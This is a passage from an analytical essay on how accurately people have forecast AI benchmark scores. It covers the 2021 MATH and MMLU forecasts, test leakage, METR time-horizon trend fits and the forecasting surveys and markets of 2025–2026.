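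The test comes to about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model in the experiment. Minerva's largest version trained on 26 billion tokens, and 2% of that would be about 370 copies. The comparison is rough, because that version is some 1,600 times as large as the biggest model in the experiment, and bigger models gain more from the same number of copies. Still, a few stray copies on homework websites are unlikely to have produced a 43-point rise.

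Training directly on a test inflates scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on a similar amount of clean data. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average by more, 18.7 points.

Google's own checks on Minerva also found little sign that it had memorized answers. Lewkowycz's team took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model answered correctly with the most agreement among its sampled answers, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems, although some MATH problems are online. When the team changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, its accuracy did not clearly drop.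 Only 160 of the 5,000 problems had a correct solution that closely matched the official one, and most of those solutions were short. Excluding all the similar solutions barely changed the score.

These checks could have missed some leakage, because twenty problems are too few to reveal a small effect and the search did not cover the general text that PaLM had learned from earlier. The Polish exam partly makes up for this, since one of the questions Google published is from the May 2022 exam, and Google had collected its web pages in January. Leakage therefore probably added a few points at most to the MATH score.

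Leaked questions could have had a larger effect on MMLU scores. If Chinchilla had seen 27.7% of the questions and remembered every answer, its score on the rest would have been (67.5 − 27.7) / 72.3, or 55%, slightly below the forecasters' median of 57.1%. With 16% leaked, it would have been about 61%. Both figures exaggerate the effect because they are calculated as if the model remembered every leaked answer and would otherwise have got all of those questions wrong. GPT-3 and the other models behind the 2021 baseline had also learned from web text, so some of their points may have come from leaked questions too. In that case, leakage would explain less of the rise.

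## Why a smooth trend is hard to extend

Forecasters in 2021 underrated the models of their day. They also projected a smooth rise in scores that was much too slow.

### A straight line with the wrong slope

Hypermind's median forecasts for MATH were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the Junes of 2022 to 2025. In log-odds, the scale on which an S-shaped rise becomes a straight line, these are −1.93, −1.32, −0.80 and 0.08. They rise about 0.69 a year from the August 2021 starting score of −2.60. A straight line at that pace gives 12%, 21%, 35% and 52%, all within about four points of the forecasts.

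The published record rose from −2.60 in August 2021 to 2.90 on 1 January 2025, or about 1.6 a year. Counted from March 2021, the pace is 1.4. The record rose more than twice as fast as the forecasters expected. These slopes are calculated from the forecasts and scores and are not figures from the contest. The table compares the forecasters' medians with a line that starts from the same 6.9% and rises at the record's average pace.

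| 30 June | Median forecast made in 2021 | Line at the record's average pace | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 23% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 61% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 89% | Between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| 2025 | 52% | 97% | At least 94.8% |

The wrong slope explains most of the error for June 2023. The median forecast was 49 points too low, while a forecast with the right slope would have been 9 points too low. The slope explains much less of the error for June 2022. The right slope would have raised that forecast by only about 11 points, leaving it 27 points too low, because Google's Minerva reached 50.3% about nine months before the average line did. Nobody could have known the average pace in 2021, so the third column doesn't show what a good forecaster should have predicted.

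The further a trend is extended, the more an error in its slope affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in August 2021 had a best guess of 0.7 log-odds a year but could not rule out half or twice that pace. By June 2025, the slower pace would have led to a score of 22% and the faster one to 94%. The contest's range for that date was about 40% to 60%, which implies slopes of 0.57 to 0.78 a year. The forecasters were in effect claiming to know the pace of progress on a new test to within about 16%, though Hypermind's cap on the width of distributions accounts for some of that.

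### Too few points to fix a slope

All the MATH scores available in August 2021 came from one paper, so they gave no pace over time. Even two dated records would have helped little. If records scatter around the underlying trend with a standard deviation s, the standard error of a fitted slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ are the dates and t̄ is their average. Take s to be 0.5 in log-odds, which is modest for a record that once moved 2.6 in a day. With two records a year apart, the standard error is 0.7 a year, as large as the slope the forecasters predicted. With five yearly records it falls to 0.16. This assumes that the scatter is random and that the trend really is a straight line, so the true uncertainty is larger.

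More data does not settle which curve to draw. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted three shapes to the record scores on several benchmarks: a straight line and two kinds of S-curve, the logistic and the lopsided Gompertz. It compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower values are better. For MMLU, with seven records, the criterion was 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the straight line. These differences are too small to choose between the shapes, yet the straight line soon passes 100% while the logistic curve levels off at 94%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve levels off at 104%, a score no system can reach. The paper describes its sample as small and its results as descriptive.

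### The inputs need forecasting too

A trend over time also hides the things that drive it. A simple way to separate them is

yearly gain = (gain per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year) + (gain from better methods).

Someone who extends a line through past scores assumes that all three terms on the right will stay the same, or that their changes will cancel out. If the first two terms are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2.25.

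All three terms were hard to judge in 2021. The first looked tiny in GPT-2's MATH scores but was later far larger in Minerva's. The second depended on how much companies would spend, and the third on methods that nobody had yet tried on the test, such as generating many solutions and taking the most common answer.

Forecasters have since lost access to some of the inputs. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Estimates of training compute exist for all 35 systems that anyone can download, but are missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. METR's task-length scores covered only closed systems, so only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR score. Costa fitted a line to those seven but did not treat it as a law, because they come from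 a narrow period and were not chosen to represent the field.

One possible defence of the 2021 forecasters is that they correctly estimated how much improvement a given amount of money would buy, but did not foresee how much companies would spend. On this view, the fair test of their forecasts is progress per dollar, which may even have been slower than they expected.

The defence depends on whether gains are measured per dollar or per doubling of spending. Suppose each doubling adds 0.5 to a score in log-odds. A forecaster expects spending to rise from $1 million to $2 million, but it rises to $8 million. The score rises by 1.5 instead of the 0.5 she expected, but she was right about the effect of spending, because each of the three doublings added 0.5. Dividing the gain by the extra dollars gives about 0.2 per million instead of the 0.5 she expected, which makes progress seem disappointing.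 Gains per doubling are the better comparison when returns diminish in this way.

Little evidence suggests that spending explains the first miss on MATH. Nobody recorded how much spending the forecasters assumed, and Steinhardt's review after one year did not list higher investment among the causes. The largest PaLM was an expensive model, but without mathematical training it scored below the median forecast, while the smallest Minerva scored twice that forecast. Spending may matter more for the later errors, because companies went on to train larger models and then spent heavily on reasoning. A wrong guess about spending is still a forecasting error, though, since the contest asked for scores by a date and anyone planning around such a forecast needs the date. Measuring progress per dollar is more useful for looking ahead, because if spending grows more slowly, yearly progress will slow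 even if each doubling of spending raises scores as much as before.

### One trend, three doubling times

METR's measure avoids the ceiling of a percentage score by asking how long a task AI systems can handle. Its current suite has 228 software tasks. Engineers attempt each one, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts with a geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's value because it could not get valid timings. For each AI system it then fits

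log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time. Success is as likely as failure when the right side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), and it doubles whenever α rises by β.

METR's original report found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, gives doubling times for three overlapping periods of the same record. The last two columns below show what each doubling time would mean for a system that starts with a one-hour horizon.

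| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 295 hours |

After two years the forecasts differ by a factor of more than twenty. The longest period covers the most data, but it includes years when companies built systems differently. The shortest reflects current methods better, but it contains the fewest models, so a burst of releases can make the trend look too steep. METR's chart doesn't show which forecast will prove right. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) looks back on a mid-January forecast of the software horizon that already seemed too low by early March.

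The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The paper instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper's curves also predicted held-out data better than METR's method.

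GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, and by METR's figures the best systems had reached about an hour by early 2025. They therefore took less than two years to cross the range where longer tasks are not much harder, and a doubling time fitted to that period includes doublings that required little extra ability. Later doublings came where longer tasks are harder, so each one represents more progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

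Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did dispute it. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and γ is the ceiling. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and had put the turning point far in the future.

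Two careful fits can disagree this much because the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. When δ₁d + δ₂ is well below zero, the formula is close to γ · e^(δ₂) · e^(δ₁d). The data then determine the growth rate δ₁ and the product γ · e^(δ₂) but not the ceiling γ itself, so a high ceiling reached late fits as well as a low one reached soon. The two teams also measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which counts every doubling equally, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate their result. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they warn that the comparison is unfair because METR was minimising a different measure of error.

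Their second model treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1-preview. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can rise exponentially at first and flatten only when the final curve does. An exponential trend could therefore consist of a series of breakthroughs, each arriving as the previous one fades. A forecaster who extends the trend must assume that the next breakthrough will come on time, and the curve doesn't show whether it will.

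METR's later measurements count against the simpler curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point, and METR's January table gives it 214 minutes, so if it lies on the curve, the ceiling is below about seven hours. But in May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. The two-part model is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterwards. METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. The suite therefore reached its limit about two months before the two forecasts separate.

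### Predicting later scores from early ones

Several 2026 papers test extrapolation under better conditions than any forecaster had in 2021. The researchers hide the later results, fit a curve to the earlier ones and measure the error.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) forecasts how AI agents' scores rise as the agents get more computation. On the AutoLab benchmark, it predicted scores at 80% and 100% of the budget from those at 20%, 40% and 60%. On EdgeBench, it predicted scores at hours 10 and 12 from the first 8 hours. Assuming that scores would stay the same gave a typical error of 3.10 points, and fitting a separate logistic curve to each model reduced that only to 2.52. In one category, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 started with similar scores but diverged as computation increased, so their early scores did not show how fast each would improve.

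Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried a much longer extrapolation. They used saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training records, from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Knowing the model, the data and the amount of compute removed nearly every other source of doubt. An S-curve relating scores to compute missed by 5.5 points on average, and a curve based on training loss missed by 5.9.

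On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, every curve accounted for over 90% of the variation in the early scores. But the S-curve missed the final score by 10.5 points and the loss curve overshot it by 9.4, so the good fit was very little help in predicting the later error. Patel and colleagues also cite Lourie and others (2025), who found that only a minority of such curves for test scores extrapolate reliably.

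Their own method checks whether a model follows an expert's written solution, for example by ranking the expert's next word among its top guesses. These measures improve steadily even while a model still answers most questions wrongly. Using them cut the average error to 2.4 points and the HellaSwag error to 0.3, although the method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. It might have helped with MATH, where right-or-wrong marking hid early progress. But it follows one model through training, while forecasters in 2021 had to predict the best result from models that companies had not yet built or announced.

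The same limit applies to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing scores from its scores on other tests. In its checks on held-out scores, describing each model with two numbers worked best, whereas Ho and colleagues used one. It also compares seven ways of transforming percentage scores, including log-odds, because models' scores bunch together near the top of easy tests and the bottom of hard ones. A forecaster in 2021 could have used this kind of method for GPT-3, but not for Minerva, which had no published scores until 2022.

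### Joining one test to the next

Old benchmarks saturate, so a long trend has to join scores from successive tests. Costa checked how well two such joins hold up. Seven systems had time horizons from both the first version of METR's suite and the current one. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 1 on the old suite went with a gain of about 1.21 on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a trend that doubled every 107 days on the old suite would double every 89 days on the new one for the same AI systems.

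The other join runs from MMLU to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using the six systems that had taken both.

| Scale used for both tests | Gain on MMLU-Pro for a gain of 1 on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit, another S-shaped scale | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

Scores on the two tests rise at almost the same pace in log-odds, but MMLU-Pro scores rise nearly a third faster in percentage points. Log-odds make the join simpler, but Costa points out that this does not make them correct, because MMLU-Pro has different questions, more options and more reasoning. Costa also calculates that a join based on only six or seven systems can reliably detect only a mismatch of about 25%, and that detecting one of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

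A long record also has fewer independent scores than total scores. Of the 71 results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's current suite. If that suite's difficulty estimates for long tasks are wrong, all 52 will share the error.

### How people extend growth

People extend exponential growth badly even when the data are clean. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. In one series, a pollution index rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 between 1970 and 1974, and participants estimated its value in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people guessed far too low, and in these experiments it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The error was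 larger for faster growth, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the estimates.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found a similar bias in a national survey of American households. The survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying it over twelve monthly instalments. They estimated the total they would repay and then the interest rate it implied, and nearly all gave too low a rate. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 tends to say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between them.

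This bias explains little of the MATH forecast. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five points on a steep curve, and people underestimated how fast it would keep rising, but the Hypermind forecasters had only one data point. They also did not expect straight-line growth. Adding the 5.8 points they forecast for the first year to each later year would have given about 30% by June 2025, and their median was 52%. They forecast that the score would multiply by about 1.6 each year, and people with this bias fail to forecast that kind of growth.

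The bias could have affected the forecasts indirectly, by leading forecasters to underestimate growth in compute and spending, which had been exponential. Both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year later seem to have made the same mistake when they put the cost of the largest training run in 2030 at $180 million or less. But nobody asked the Hypermind forecasters how they made their MATH forecasts, so this explanation is a guess.

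Overly narrow intervals are a better-supported explanation for part of the surprise. In 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini analysed intervals that readers of his website had given for questions about AI, and found them too narrow. These readers were volunteers and may differ from paid forecasters, but Eli Lifland found the same mistake in his own record, and the tournament's superforecasters made it with MATH.

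Ordinary overconfidence cannot explain the 2021 miss. If the forecasters had doubled their uncertainty about the slope, the contest's range for June 2025 would have widened from 40%–60% to about 31%–69%. The record had already reached 94.8% six months before that date, and including it would have required an interval about seven times as wide in log-odds. Wider intervals would have made the miss less embarrassing, but the centre of the forecast would still have been too low.

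### What earlier benchmarks suggested

MATH had no history in 2021, but a forecaster could have used the history of other benchmarks. The Dynabench paper showed that models were passing human performance sooner on newer tests. This took about 18 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about six on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks released in 2018, it took about one year. MATH was also a language benchmark, so GLUE was the closest match of the three.

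Owain Evans gives the example of LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word. The best LAMBADA score rose by 2.5 in log-odds within a year, 3.6 times as fast as the forecasters expected MATH scores to rise. At that pace, the best MATH score would have risen from 6.9% in August 2021 to 39% in June 2022, or to 67% if the 6.9% is dated to March 2021, when MATH came out. Minerva scored 50.3%, between the two projections.

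One fast example could not have justified a median of 50%, but a forecaster could have allowed for a fast rise without a median that high. If more than one in twenty new language benchmarks rose as fast as LAMBADA, a forecaster should have put at least 5% of the probability for June 2022 on scores of about 39% or higher. A score of 50.3% would still have been unlikely under that forecast, but the forecast range would have come much closer to including it.

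Forecasters also had grounds to doubt that progress would speed up. Well-known benchmark histories are a biased sample, because researchers keep reporting scores on tests where they make progress and lose interest in the others. Progress was slow on one test in the contest, robustness on CIFAR-10, which fell short of its forecast in 2022. The record of earlier AI predictions gave no reason to expect faster progress either. Open Philanthropy (2023) notes that a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions had found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated the speed of progress. A month later, the Hypermind forecasters began entering MATH predictions that turned out to be much too low.

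## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, anyone predicting AI benchmark scores could look up several years of dated results and read about the inaccurate forecasts for MATH and MMLU. Some forecasts made since then were very accurate, but others, including early 2026 forecasts for a hard mathematics test, were as far off as the 2021 forecasts for MATH.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

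AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked people to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of advanced AI. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch's reviewer thought the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.

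| Benchmark | Task | Best score when the survey opened (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning problems, where human experts score 1 | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
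| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while people were still answering, which is why the table gives two starting scores for some tests.

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because the errors of two groups offset each other. The median of those who answered before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The second group may have overreacted to one big jump. They also started from OpenAI's own test, which had put o3 at about 25%, while Epoch, whose tests determined the final result, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

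Epoch's reviewer had made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% by December. He thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half were at graduate level. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor predictor of whether a model could solve it, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

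Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and the reviewer found two likely errors in their explanations. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. It was sensible to consider what companies would report as well as what models could do, since the forecasts were of published scores, but this second group misjudged the companies.

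The median forecast was clearly too high on only one of the five tests, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies work hard to raise this score, and that scores climb fast in the middle of an S-curve. The reviewer agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the best score had stopped at 80.9%. He doubted that faulty questions were the reason, since other analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty.

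Faulty questions are a better explanation, given an audit OpenAI published in February 2026. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. The respondents may have correctly forecast how well models would write code but misjudged the highest score possible on the benchmark.

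The RE-Bench and OSWorld results are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that month are hard to compare. Epoch also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after finishing the review, so the share of intervals in the table may refer to the lower figure.

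Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. Averaged over the five tests, 81% of the intervals contained the result. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals for a test predicted the same score. The nearly 700 intervals therefore amount to about five independent observations. The result is still a large improvement on 2021, when the MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90% interval.

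### Revenue

The same respondents forecast revenue much less accurately. They expected the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the result.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest had told respondents that total revenue was $4.7 billion, a number that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure. The same multiple of the newer figure gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual result. Many respondents wrote that they had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

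Revenue, unlike a percentage score, has no ceiling, and when it grows several-fold a year, a one-year forecast will be badly wrong if the growth rate changes. Forecasts have been too low again in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and makes forecasts, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and that they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted $225 billion for the leading companies, which he thinks may be too high.

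### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. It publishes the answers from this Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in waves.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53% rather than the institute's 33%, but both are far above the median forecast for 2026.

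A reader's comment under the institute's article makes the miss look smaller. The hard set contained only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the best four models had solved one each, so the median forecast of 14% meant roughly two problems and GPT-5.2's 33% meant five. A model with a true success rate of 20% on such problems will solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. Among four such models with independent results, there is an even chance that at least one will do so. The record is the best result of any model, so on a small test luck tends to raise it. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 raised that total by only two.

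From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

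The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the pace METR first reported for its 50% horizon. They may have used this published long-run trend, which by then was slower than the recent one. But for the longer term, the median expert expected a horizon of eight hours only in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so these forecasts imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028 and the public in 2037. People often answer such questions separately without checking that the answers are consistent, so the experts' two forecasts may not reflect a single view of the future.

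Other waves covered achievements that are harder to score. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts put the chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. Panellists with high estimates often cited the head of DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or so. Those with low estimates tended to ignore or dismiss such statements. They pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, and several forecasters noted that AI systems still solved under 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

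In September 2026, OpenAI said it had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one of these problems by the end of 2027 at 7%. He notes that mathematicians may need years to check the solution, so the forecast is not settled. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

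In the wave published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary differs greatly from its full report. AI quickly closed most of the gap with superforecasters. An analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI systems had drawn level with them, and on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The two latest waves, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover catastrophes and benefits, so they add little about test scores.

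### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest of the four tiers of Epoch AI's FrontierMath. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%. OpenAI had access to 28 of these problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. The model solved half of the 20 withheld problems and only 18% of the 28, so access to the solutions does not explain the score.

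On 12 June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

In log-odds, Tier 4 rose by 6.6, from −2.9 to 3.7, while MATH rose by 5.5 in nearly four years. The two tests do not share a scale, and the corrected version of Tier 4 differs slightly from the original. If some of the errors caused right answers to be marked wrong, the early Tier 4 scores were too low. Early MATH scores were also too low, for other reasons.

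Several people had recorded forecasts before the rise. On Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events, prices show the probability that users give each outcome. In Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, the median forecast on 23 February 2026 was a score of about 64% for the end of the year, and users gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. On 9 May the median was about 68%, and users still gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance and gave 80% or more a 16% chance.

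By 16 June, five weeks later, the price on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* implied a 98.9% chance of a Tier 4 score of at least 80%. The market behind the February and May prices had only 24 traders and then 33, so those prices are weak evidence of what informed people expected. Its rules allowed for a corrected set of questions, but the traders could not know how much a correction would raise scores. Even so, the result was as far into the tail of their forecast as Minerva's MATH score was in the 2021 forecast.

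Forecasts for the main FrontierMath set, Tiers 1 to 3, did not steadily improve as the end of 2026 approached. In December 2024, with the best published score at 2%, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 29%. In July 2025, Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 57% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026. By April 2026 the first market, which had different traders and a higher threshold, had risen only to 35%, although more results were available by then. Todd gives the score in September 2026 as 94%, above both thresholds.

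Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030 when he joined the panel in August 2025. He says he was more optimistic than most of its members. The score passed his 2026 forecast before the end of 2025.

Scores on one test can jump like this even while the average across tests rises steadily. The best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks has lately risen by about 14 points a year, or 16 points over Tier 4's fourteen months, so Tier 4's log-odds rose by about 0.4 for each index point. A forecaster who knew that pace exactly but overestimated the test's difficulty by four index points, which is less than four months of progress, would predict 50% on a day when the real score was 84%.

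### Errors in the other direction

The record on Metaculus does not show that forecasters are always too cautious about AI, so raising every forecast would not reliably correct their errors. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) analysed a set of questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Across those 69, Prieto found no overall bias, because the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts.

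The errors differed by category, though. Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators were also slightly too high, but that could be chance. Prieto warned against reading too much into the contrast. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the number of papers posted in half a year depends on conference deadlines.

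He also found that the crowd did only a little better than a forecast spread evenly over the possible range, beating it on about 70% of the questions. The crowd's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, and the biggest misses did not come from a surprise paper on the last day.

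In the July 2021 analysis that had hinted at the opposite bias, the users' probabilities on 41 yes-or-no questions implied that about 17 of the developments would happen by their deadlines, but 11 did. AI developments tend to arrive together, so the 41 questions provide less evidence than 41 independent ones would. On questions about dates, users had thought five events at least 75% likely to have happened by the time of the analysis. Only two had, although Metaculus may have settled one of the other three incorrectly. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, studied 22 questions with forecasts from the winter of 2020–21 and found decent accuracy and calibration. None of these studies covers the forecasts of 2025 and 2026.

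Forecasters who expect very fast progress have also had to move their dates back. AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised in July to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeover of research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In 2021 Lifland had underestimated progress on MATH by more than the crowd did, but the scenario he helped write four years later overestimated the pace of progress. Revenue was the exception. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario at that time.

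### What separated good forecasts from bad ones

| Benchmark and deadline | Months ahead | Score to start from | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 9 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 11 | 50.3% | 73% | 69.6% | 0.2 too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | About 12 | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | None |
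| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | About 12 | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 too high |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | About 12 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | About 12 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 too low |
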